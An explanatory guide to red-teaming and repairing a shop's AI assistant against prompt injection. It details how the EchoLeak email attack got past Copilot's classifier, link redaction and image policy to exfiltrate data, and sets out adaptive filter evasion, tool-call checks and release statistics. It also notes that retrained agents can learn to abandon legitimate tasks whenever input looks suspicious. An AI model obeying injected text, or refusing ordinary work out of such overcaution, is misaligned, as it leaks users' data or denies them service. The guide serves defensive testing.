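Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. The victim didn't have to click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each control:

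| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep injections in emails and documents away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It recognised one way of writing a link or image but missed others that the display accepted |
| Browser image policy | Load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request and so relayed the data |
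| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer used | The email got Copilot to leave it out |

In the shop's terms, the classifier and the link redaction both received hostile text and let it through, and the browser policy then allowed the data to leave. Copilot's login didn't help, because the attacker never needed to use Copilot. Ravia knows of no setting that a customer's administrator could have changed to prevent the attack.

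The researchers' first version needed the victim to click a link, a later one needed the victim to accept an invitation to a website, and only the final version needed neither. A tester who had stopped at the first version would have recorded a less serious flaw with the same underlying cause.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates the first repair work to April 2025 and the full server-side fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft called the flaw critical but said that nobody had exploited it and that users didn't need to act. Microsoft's short entry in the public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), doesn't describe the failed controls or the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the links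 and images in question from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages.

Reddy and Gujral also include a table of which defences would have stopped each step, but they ran no experiments, and the table conflicts with their text. They write that strictly separating outside content from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but the table marks that measure as failing to stop the final leak. Their analysis is useful for deciding what to test, but it isn't evidence that any of these defences works.

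EchoLeak has two official CVSS scores: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that the harm crossed into another component and slightly affected integrity, but the database's assessors disagreed on both points. The disagreement about components alone is enough to raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It is understandable, because CVSS was designed for software with clear internal boundaries and a language model has none between an outsider's email and an internal file. Neither score measures how often the attack worked, and Ravia gives no success rate.

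Other standard labels fit no better. The record classes EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements", a category that suits the punctuation in a SQL injection but not an email in ordinary prose. It also includes an automated estimate that EchoLeak had a 7.2% chance of being exploited within 30 days. That estimate dates from November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft's fix.

Similar leaks have occurred before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, also delivered by email, that hid data taken from the victim's inbox in a link. Researchers reported it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it in July. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August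 2026. The security firm Varonis had found the flaw, which leaked data through a crafted web address.

Microsoft (2025) says in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it fixes each reported flaw and also looks for variants. The record since 2024 suggests that this is hard to do completely. A finding should therefore give the general route, such as "private data can leave through anything the browser loads", and list the known variants beneath it.

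### Storing injections that work

A successful injection remains a usable attack until the shop repairs the gap, and it may work on other companies' assistants after that. The shop should keep the texts and traces in an encrypted store that only the testers and the relevant developers can open, and log who opens them. Ordinary tickets should carry only the reference number.

The store also has to be out of reach of AI tools. Many companies use assistants that search tickets and shared documents, and one of these could retrieve a stored injection and follow it. OWASP's examples include an injection hidden in a support ticket. Keeping the texts in encrypted files, outside any folder that an assistant indexes, prevents this.

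Traces from the test copy contain only fake customers, but a trace from the live assistant may include real addresses, which the tester should remove or mask. After the repair, the shop should keep the injections as regression tests, as Reddy and Gujral recommend for every failure. It should also replace any canary value that has leaked, so that a later leak can't be confused with the old one.

### Reporting to a supplier

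The shop can fix finding 14 itself, since the missing ownership check is in its own tool. The tester should report the 30 wordings that the detector missed to the detector's supplier, and the model's tendency to follow forged tool results to the model's supplier. Before reporting either problem, the tester should try to reproduce it without the shop's own prompts and data. If it disappears, the cause may be in the shop's application.

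tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that an AI feature has no exact specification to compare a reported fault with, and that the fault may not recur on a second attempt. A report should therefore give the number of runs and successes, the exact versions and settings, and the harm, demonstrated with fake data. The shop should send it through the supplier's private security channel and agree on a date before publishing anything. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and five to fix the 2024 flaw, so the shop needs its own protection in the meantime.

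The supplier may reply that the report describes a known limitation. Microsoft counts an indirect injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. It reasons that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so influence alone can't be a flaw. This rule is sensible and close to the shop's own decision to count events rather than odd replies. Under it, the supplier will probably close a report that the model obeyed the tester's text, but may keep open a report that the model sent a customer's address to a stranger.

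The rule leaves room for dispute. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed four reports about Copilot from the researcher John Russell because the issues did not qualify as security vulnerabilities. They included a leak of the system prompt and a way around file upload limits. TecnetOne reports that some experts then saw an unavoidable result of how language models work, while Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. His comparison is good evidence that a supplier can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that Claude would resist a reworded attack or that the leaked prompt harmed anyone.

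Checkmarx, a security firm, reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a leak in Copilot Chat that needed no click, because Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability. Google, according to Checkmarx, blocks the same route in Gemini by refusing to display outside images. If this account is accurate, Microsoft's decision is hard to reconcile with its own definition, which lists data theft as a security impact.

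A supplier's refusal doesn't change what the shop could lose, so the finding stays open. Someone at the shop owns it, records the supplier's answer, and repeats the test whenever the supplier releases a new version.

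## Strengthening the controls and checking the repair

A repair should remove the cause of a finding, and the record of finding 14 lists two causes. The filter never receives notes typed at checkout, and the order-lookup tool never checks whose order it returns. A developer in a hurry might instead block the text that the tester used.

### Blocking the text that worked

The adaptive search has already found 200 wordings of the same attack. Blocking the original wording would take minutes but would leave the other 199 unblocked. A broader rule could block the forged heading they share, but an attacker could evade it by changing the heading. That rule could also flag harmless messages, because customers paste genuine order summaries with similar headings.

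*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) shows how quickly an attacker can get round such rules. The researchers put three secrets in a model's system prompt and compared nine configurations, one of them with no defence. An attacking model sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to write the next ten. In one sequence, the defence blocked a message containing "system prompt", but one with a near-synonym got an answer. The attacker kept the near-synonym, reworded the message again and extracted almost everything. An input filter that combined pattern rules with a language-model detector failed in round 39, sooner than any other defence in the long runs.

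A blocking rule is still a sensible stopgap while the developer works on the cause, provided that the finding stays open.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Repair | What it closes | Cost to ordinary users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the missed channel through the filter | Injections in that channel that the detector recognises | False alarms on text that used to pass | The detector misses an injection, or someone adds another channel |
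| Give the filter and the model the same text | Injections that only the model could read | The assistant may lose comments or speaker notes | An update or a new file type separates the two texts again |
| Narrow the accepted format | Written instructions in that field | Customers can't enter unusual requests | An attacker moves to a field that still accepts free text |
| Lower the detector's threshold | Attacks that scored just below the old one | More false alarms wherever the threshold applies | An attacker rewords the text until its score drops |
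| Retrain the detector or the model | Techniques similar to the training examples | The assistant may abandon harmless tasks | An attacker uses an unfamiliar technique |
| Remove or restrict the action | Every injection that needs that action | Some legitimate requests fail | An attacker does similar harm with a permitted action |

The first repair works best if the developer puts the filter where the application assembles the model's input. If the developer connects it only to the checkout page, the shop will have the same gap when it adds another source of notes. Filtering at the point of assembly would also stop the blocked email from returning when the customer mentions it, because the application would check the email on every fetch. Attachments need a single extraction step whose output goes to both the filter and the model.

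The shop could restrict the checkout note to a menu of delivery options and a short field for a gate code. It could also leave notes out of the lookup result. The assistant needs only the parcel's status and date to say where it is, so only customers who ask whether the driver will see their note would notice a difference.

Changing the threshold would do nothing for finding 14, because the filter never saw the injection.

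Removing an action is the most reliable repair, but it can disable the service. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) compared defences on three commercial models, with 750 attacks for each. Attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time with no defence and never under full enforcement, which rejected privileged requests according to where they came from. But full enforcement also rejected every harmless privileged request from a user or a tool. Similarly, switching off the shop's refunds would stop refund attacks but also block legitimate refunds. Restricting refunds to the amount the customer paid, with staff approval above £50, keeps most of the protection with much less disruption to the service.

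### Retraining on the attacks that testers found

Developers can also collect the injections that worked and train the model to resist them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. PIPETTE, the November 2026 study by He and colleagues, reports that the number of injections in such a collection is a poor guide to its value.

He and colleagues ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

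Both copies then faced three attacks that were absent from training, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. One was a fixed attack that forges chat formatting, and the other two were searches of up to about 250 attempts per task. He and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) of whichever attack did best. It was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate recorded good behaviour:

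| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |

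PISmith's collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. Even for 19 tasks against 11, the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (33% to 63%, and 16% to 43%). He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks from those where fixed attacks had broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate the ASR across AgentDojo. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a stronger model, but much weaker evidence that they produce a worse one.

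#### Many attacks, few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few strategies. For example, an attacking model might find that it can redirect the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished. It could then earn more reward by repeating that claim on other tasks than by looking for a new approach. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A defender trained on thousands of such variants might learn to resist one strategy and remain open to others.

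To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out task details such as account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a short list of strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a set of unseen attacks. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine checkpoints.

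These scores support the explanation but don't prove it. Nobody has compared the rating model's judgements with people's, and the collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled tasks. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

#### How PIPETTE trains the attacker and the defender

PIPETTE gives its attacking model an extra reward for new strategies:

coverage reward = s × (1 − E)

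Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known strategies explain the injection. A successful rewording of an old attack has an E close to 1 and gets almost no extra reward, while a successful attack that uses a new strategy gets close to 1. PIPETTE updates the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so the attacker can't keep getting rewarded for the same discovery.

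This attacker broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections, more than PISmith. Its strategies also explained more of the unseen attacks, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Models trained on its collection had the lowest ASR in all four comparisons, so a large collection does no harm if it is also varied.

The second half of PIPETTE deals with a side effect of retraining. Under the ordinary reward, an agent gets zero whether it obeys an injection or ignores it but abandons the user's task, so it can learn to stop whenever its data looks suspicious. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection cut Llama's benign utility from 40.21% to 15.46%.

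PIPETTE instead trains the agent to make two checks before acting: whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It also scores each token the agent writes:

token reward = log(P₁ / P₂)

P₁ is the token's probability when the developer tells the model to ignore the injection, and P₂ is its probability when the developer tells the model to follow it. Tokens that help with the user's task tend to get a positive score. The developer can calculate both probabilities in training because they know which text is the injection. Nobody knows this in live use, so the agent must already have learned the difference.

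#### PIPETTE against PromptGuard and CaMeL

He and colleagues compared the complete method with other defences under five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The other defences included the detector PromptGuard and CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. The table shows results on Qwen3-4B, averaged over the five attacks.

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
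|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 61.86% | 44.48% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 63.92% | 25.52% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 57.73% | 37.05% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 64.95% | 57.86% |

PromptGuard's main drawback on Qwen3-4B appeared only under attack, so measuring just ASR and benign utility would have missed it. PromptGuard discarded every item it flagged, including information the agent needed for the user's task. Under the attack that forged chat formatting, it cut the ASR to 0.24%, compared with 1.43% for PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. The agent completed 33.81% with CaMeL and 58.10% with PIPETTE.

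The searches of up to about 250 attempts were harder to resist. The more successful one succeeded on 2.5% of the 40 selected tasks on Llama, 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 17.5%, 70% and 92.5% for the undefended models. On Qwen3.6-27B, utility under attack fell from 97.5% to 90% in the same test. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and received no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so an informed attacker with a stronger model might do considerably better.

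Retraining the attacker can also change which defence looks best. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to respond as if an injection were absent. One teaches the model to reproduce its answer to the clean input, and the other its internal state just before answering that input. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on answers had the lower ASR in one set of fixed attacks (4.4% against 29.6%) but the higher ASR when an attacker trained against each defended model (57.4% against 37.0%).

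Most shops can't retrain a commercial model, but they can retrain a detector or ask its supplier to do so. For finding 14, the shop should select a few examples of each distinct technique instead of sending all 200 wordings, add harmless look-alikes, and keep the held-out cases out of the training data. When a supplier says it trained on thousands of successful attacks, the shop can ask how many techniques those attacks covered. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends this question and also recommends asking how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts.

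### Output checks

In the study by Deep and colleagues, the output filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt. Nothing leaked in 500 rounds, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences. Each of the other defences leaked secrets within 300 rounds when used alone. When all of them were combined without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never a secret.

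Deep and colleagues ran more than 20,000 attacks in their study and report no leaks in the 15,000 that made up the stress test. The stress test total is unclear, because they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

An output filter has an easier task than an input filter because it only has to find a few known strings, while an input filter has to recognise endless ways of asking for them. But the task was so narrow that a perfect result was almost inevitable. The scoring program looked for exact matches, as the filter did, so a secret that was encoded or spelled out letter by letter could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that they didn't test multi-message conversations. They don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked. Their firm, Swept AI, sells the kind of testing that the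 paper recommends.

The result is useful to the shop wherever a leak has a known form. Before sending a reply, the application can search it for canary values and compare any address or order number with other customers' records. It should normalise the reply first, for the same reason it normalises input. The check has to allow for gift orders, and it will miss an address that the assistant paraphrases as "the blue house opposite the station". It also can't stop an £80 refund, because the assistant can issue one without writing anything suspicious.

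### Limits on what the tools can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the access its task requires. NVIDIA recommends giving an agent the same permissions as the person using it. The shop's lookup tool can currently read every order, although the customer in the conversation needs only their own. NVIDIA also advises blocking all outside connections except those on a short list and keeping passwords and keys where the agent can't read them. Blocking connections slowed NVIDIA's own testers considerably, but in some cases they still obtained credentials by getting the agent to print them in the chat, so the two measures work best together.

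A tool-call check applies a fixed rule to each action the model proposes. It ignores how the model arrived at the proposal, so persuading the model doesn't help an attacker whose call breaks the rule. The shop can turn its existing rules into three such checks:

- The lookup tool returns an order only if it belongs to the account that is logged in.
- The refund tool requires a matching approval record for any amount above £50, counting earlier refunds on the same order.
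- The email tool takes the recipient from the customer's account and accepts no address from the model.

The checks also help when there is no attacker. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline assistant whose tools, like the shop's, would carry out any well-formed request. In 78% of its failures, the assistant left the wrong data in the database and no tool reported an error. With the small model GPT-4o mini, four fixed checks raised the share of completed tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement. When a check blocked a forbidden cancellation, for example, the assistant could try something else.

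Almost all of that improvement came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend auditing every check separately. The shop could do this by reading a sample of the calls each check rejects in ordinary traffic.

A language model could also judge each proposed call. This would handle rules too vague to program, but it takes longer and is itself open to injection. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks. It reports that a rebuilt model-based verifier added 74% to the average running time on the airline tasks, while a fixed check took microseconds.

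### Approval by staff

A person can judge things a fixed rule can't, such as whether a refund claim is plausible. The approval screen should take the amount, order and recipient from the tool call. If it shows only the assistant's summary, an injection could make the assistant describe an £80 refund as a routine delivery update.

Repeated requests weaken this control. Suppose staff approve 5% of fraudulent refund requests, and an injection makes the assistant request the same refund 20 times. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 64%. A limit of two requests per conversation lowers it to about 10%.

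Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found the same pattern in a simulation. Their simulated reviewer initially caught 90% of forbidden actions but became less reliable as requests accumulated. With no other control, an attacker in complete command of the model eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Limiting the model to one request per run cut that to 17.3% of runs. These figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, so they support setting a limit but don't predict how the shop's staff would perform.

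### CaMeL and Progent

Some systems apply such rules throughout an agent. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and it writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted content but can't call tools. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to email them the courier's latest message. The planning model writes three steps: look up the order, extract the message, and send it to the address on the account. The second model reads the courier's note, and an injection in it might corrupt the extracted message. But the injection can't add a refund to the plan, and the policy can refuse any recipient address that came from the note.

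According to Aljumaily and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in tests by CaMeL's developers, compared with 84% for an agent without it. A fixed plan works poorly when untrusted text has to influence the next action, such as when a customer asks the assistant to read a supplier's email and do whatever it requires.

CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent harm that consists only of text, such as a misleading summary. It treats the user's request as trusted, so a dishonest customer could ask for someone else's order, and the shop would still need its ownership check.

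Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. It doesn't track where an argument came from, so if the rules allow emails to any address, Progent allows the email whether the address came from the customer or from an injection.

An independent evaluation published in June 2026 set out a protocol for adaptive tests of such systems and tried it on Progent, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. The attack targeted the one part of Progent that relies on a language model, which can widen the rules as a task proceeds. The injection presented the attacker's action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. These are the averages over three runs:

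| Test | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, and Progent's developers had found similarly low attack success rates in their own adaptive tests. But the June attack was a single handwritten template that didn't change after failures, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three task groups, no attack worked even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two. The evaluators' firm bases its own security products on this type of defence, although they say a stronger attack might succeed.

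The agent also completed far fewer of the users' tasks with Progent. Each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, because a model had to write and update the rules. A shop with three tools and a few written rules could avoid most of these extra calls by programming the checks itself.

### Sending forbidden calls directly to a tool

When an attack on the whole assistant fails, the new check may never have run, because the model may have ignored the injection. The tester therefore needs to send forbidden calls directly to the tool.

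Aljumaily and colleagues show how much an ordinary attack test can miss. They wrote 33 harmful variants of tool calls, which disguised a forbidden argument by, for example, adding a second recipient to a list or changing how a file path was written. They then gave all 33 to four types of check:

| Check | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|
| Is the tool on the permitted list? | 27 of 33 |
| Does the argument, as written, look acceptable? | 18 of 33 |
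| Does it look acceptable after normalisation? | 6 of 33 |
| Does the user's task need this exact call? | 1 of 33 |

When they attacked two small open models with fixed injections instead, the second and third checks looked about equally effective. Attacks succeeded in 10% and 9% of runs on one model, and 21% and 22% on the other. The injections didn't vary how the arguments were written, so the stronger check had nothing extra to stop.

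The shop's tester can send a set of calls like this to the lookup tool while logged in as the first test customer:

| Call | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The customer's own order | Return the order |
| The same order number with spaces and small letters | Return the order |
| The second customer's order | Refuse |
| The second customer's order number with spaces and small letters | Refuse |
| A list containing one order from each customer | Refuse |
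| The second customer's order, with that customer's account number in an extra field | Refuse |
| A partial number that matches several customers' orders | Refuse |
| The second customer's order while the accounts database is offline | Refuse |

The last call tests what happens when the check breaks down. In Reddy and colleagues' system, a call goes ahead if the check itself has an error. That is reasonable when the aim is to complete more tasks, but it would let an attacker past the shop's check whenever the accounts database failed. The shop should refuse the lookup and ask the customer to try again.

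### Repairing finding 14

The developer changes the lookup tool to take the account number from the login session, where the model can't alter it, and to give the same "order not found" reply for another customer's order as for an order that doesn't exist. The developer also makes the application run the filter on every lookup result before adding it to the model's input. The developer tells the tester about these changes but hasn't seen the held-out cases or the new variants.

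The tester begins with the direct calls. The new check refuses five of the six forbidden ones but allows the list, because it tests only the first order number. Attacks through the assistant might not have revealed this for months. The developer corrects the check, and the tester repeats the calls before moving on to the assistant. The results might look like this:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
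|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that return data | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Original injection, 20 new conversations | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The 200 known wordings | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 30 fresh variants with the same goal | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Held-out cases, five runs each | 5 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Order-note paths broken by the informed attacker | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

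Zero successes in 20 runs of the original case would by itself be consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%. The traces are better evidence that each repair stops this injection without the other. With the filter off, the model still requests the other customer's order in 15 of 20 conversations, and the tool rejects the request every time. With the filter on and the ownership check off, the filter blocks the note in all 20.

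**Known and fresh wordings.** None of the 200 known wordings gets an address, but 30 still pass the detector, so the tester keeps the separate record for that gap open. The 30 fresh variants use five techniques from each of the six classes. Where a class has fewer than five, the tester uses all of them and makes up the number with different sub-techniques. The tester also runs the fresh variants on the old version, because a variant that never worked can't show whether the repair is effective. Seventeen worked on the old version, and all of them now fail.

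The tester gives the developer only the totals and the affected channels for the held-out cases. The two attacks that still succeed are in an email and an attachment, which this repair doesn't cover. If attacks in held-out order notes had still revealed addresses while the known wordings failed, the developer would probably have fixed only the known examples, not the cause.

The new adaptive attack gives the informed attacker a description of both changes and 200 attempts on each of the four order-note paths, up to 800 runs in total. The attacker can no longer obtain another customer's data. But using wordings that the detector misses, it still obtains an £80 refund, has an email sent to an outside address and extracts the canary value from the system prompt. Finding 14 covered only one goal, and the refund and email tools still carry out any well-formed request.

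The developer therefore adds the planned checks to those two tools, and the tester repeats the direct calls and the full adaptive run. This time the attacker gets only the canary value. The shop has rated that leak as low because the system prompt contains nothing sensitive. It starts searching outgoing replies for the exact canary value and accepts that an encoded version could still get through.

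**Harmless traffic.** A fall from 90 to 88 completed tasks could be chance, so the tester reads the traces of the two new failures. In one, the filter flagged a courier's instruction to ring the bell and leave the parcel with a neighbour, and the application discarded the whole lookup result. In the other, a customer asked about an order they had placed as a guest before opening an account. The developer changes the application to remove only the flagged note, and the first task completes again. For the second, the shop decides to pass guest orders to staff.

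The original 1,000 harmless messages came from the chat and contained no order notes, so the tester also runs the filter on 200 genuine notes with names and addresses removed. The filter flags nine of them, or 4.5%. The shop accepts that rate because the application now drops only the note, and the assistant can still report the parcel's status. The tester then reruns every test in the table on the final version, because later changes could have undone an earlier repair. The tester also adds the cases to the regression suite for future releases.

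## Fitting the tests into a wider security programme

An injection that used to fail can start to work when a developer connects a new source of order notes or the model's supplier releases an update, even if nobody has changed the fix that blocked it. The shop therefore has to keep testing, but attacking the whole assistant takes an hour and a half, so it can't do this after every minor code change, such as a corrected typo.

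### Which test runs when

| Test | When it runs | What it finds that the others miss | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter tests and direct tool calls | Every code change | A channel that has lost its filter, or a tool check that the change has broken | Developer making the change |
| Regression suite on the whole assistant | Every change of model, system prompt, tool, detector or data source, and once a week | Old gaps that have reopened because the model behaves differently | Lead developer |
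| Adaptive tests | Before each release | New wordings that beat the current defences | Security tester |
| Human testers | Twice a year, and when the assistant gains a tool or channel | Attack routes missing from the test plan | Security tester |
| Monitoring | All the time | Attacks on real traffic | Operations staff |
| Bug bounty | After launch | Ideas from people who have never seen the test plan | Head of security |

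The filter tests and direct tool calls take seconds, so a developer can wait for the result before merging a change. At 100 runs a minute, the 1,400 static runs take 14 minutes. The adaptive search takes up to 80 minutes, and a person then has to confirm the successes.

Suppose a developer shortens the system prompt. The filter doesn't read the system prompt, so every filter test still passes, but the assistant may now follow instructions in order notes that it used to ignore. Only a test of the whole assistant would reveal that. The weekly run covers changes made outside the shop, such as an update to a hosted model. If the supplier offers a fixed model version, the shop should use it and test the next version before switching.

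The published minimums are looser. OWASP recommends running injection tests regularly and at least before deployment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* call for assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. Testing once a year is safe only if the shop counts a rewritten system prompt as a significant change.

As with any repair, the developers shouldn't own the held-out cases. Someone other than the developer with the deadline should also decide whether a release that misses its limit goes ahead.

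In production, the shop needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct an attack. OWASP recommends logging the input, the detection signals it triggered, the model version, the output and any blocking action. It also recommends logs that reveal tampering. One method is to store a signed record with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the input, output and processing details. If someone later edits any of these, they no longer match the hash.

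The detector makes a poor alarm because about 100 of the shop's 109 daily flags would be false. Refused tool calls are more useful, because ordinary customers seldom trigger a refusal by requesting somebody else's order, except when they ask about a guest order. The shop can also plant a decoy customer record in the live system. Any lookup of that record is worth investigating, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

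A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The shop should publish its failure conditions as the bounty's rules, so that researchers know a leaked address qualifies but a rude reply doesn't. It should also give them test accounts. If few reports arrive in a month, the prizes may be too small to attract researchers, so a low count isn't good evidence that the defences work.

### Setting a limit for release

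Suppose attacks now succeed in 1% of regression runs, and the shop wants to block any release in which the rate has risen to 5%. It might run 60 attacks and block the release if any succeed. If the runs are independent and each attack succeeds with probability p, a release passes with probability (1 − p)^60. At p = 5% this is about 5%, so the rule catches the rise about 95% of the time. But at p = 1% it is only about 55%, so the rule also blocks an unchanged assistant about 45% of the time.

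Developers who see nearly half of their harmless releases stopped will learn to rerun the test. Rerunning it defeats the rule, because an assistant with a 5% rate has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

A better rule uses more runs and allows a few successes. The chance of passing with at most c successes in n runs is:

P(pass) = Σ (from i = 0 to c) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

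| Rule | Stops a release at 5% | Stops an unchanged release at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 runs, no successes allowed | 95% | 45% |
| 60 runs, one allowed | 81% | 12% |
| 150 runs, three allowed | 95% | 6% |
| 200 runs, four allowed | 97% | 5% |
| 60 runs; if one to four succeed, 140 more, with four allowed in all 200 | 94% | 4% |

Allowing one success in 60 runs cuts needless stops but misses nearly one bad release in five. With 200 runs, the shop can keep both errors low. The two-stage rule does almost as well and needs only about 123 runs on average for an unchanged assistant. These rules work only if the shop chooses one in advance and treats a second try as an exception that needs approval.

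Real cases differ in difficulty, so the percentages are approximate. An average can also hide a complete change in one case. In a suite of 40 cases with five runs each, a case that used to fail and now always succeeds would exceed the limit of four successes by itself. In the full suite of 280 cases, a 1% rate gives about 14 successes in 1,400 runs, so five more could easily pass unnoticed. The shop can add a rule that any case with at least two successes in its five runs gets 20 more runs. If every case had a true rate of 1%, about one release in four would trigger a needless recheck in the full suite. A case whose rate had risen to 50% would trigger a recheck 81% of the time.

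Small rises in the attack success rate are harder to catch. A release with a 2% rate passes the 200-run rule 63% of the time, and several such releases in a row could each look acceptable compared with the one before. The shop should compare every release with a fixed baseline and add up the results. Over five releases, a 2% rate gives about 20 successes in 1,000 runs, compared with about ten at 1%.

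Zero tolerance is still the right rule for controls that don't vary. The lookup tool should always return the same result for the same direct call, so one wrong result means the code is broken. So does one attack through the assistant that obtains another customer's address, because the ownership check should prevent that whatever the model does.

The shop also needs a minimum score on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, a developer could meet the attack limit by making the assistant refuse more often. If the assistant normally completes 90% of ordinary tasks, requiring at least 84 out of 100 would fail an unchanged version about 2% of the time and catch a fall to 80% about 81% of the time.

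The choice of 1% and 5% depends on how much harm a successful attack would do to the shop, and has no statistical basis. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes guidance on acceptable scores and the amount of testing for different contexts.

### What OWASP, NIST and MITRE ask for

In November 2025 OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide, which it calls the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The guide has 32 tests, of which 14 cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. It has separate tests for direct injection, indirect injection, prompt disclosure, leaks of sensitive data and the limits on an agent's behaviour. It also covers bias, hallucination and explainability, because OWASP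 regards trustworthiness as a wider goal than security. A company could therefore report that it had completed most of the guide without having tested for indirect injection.

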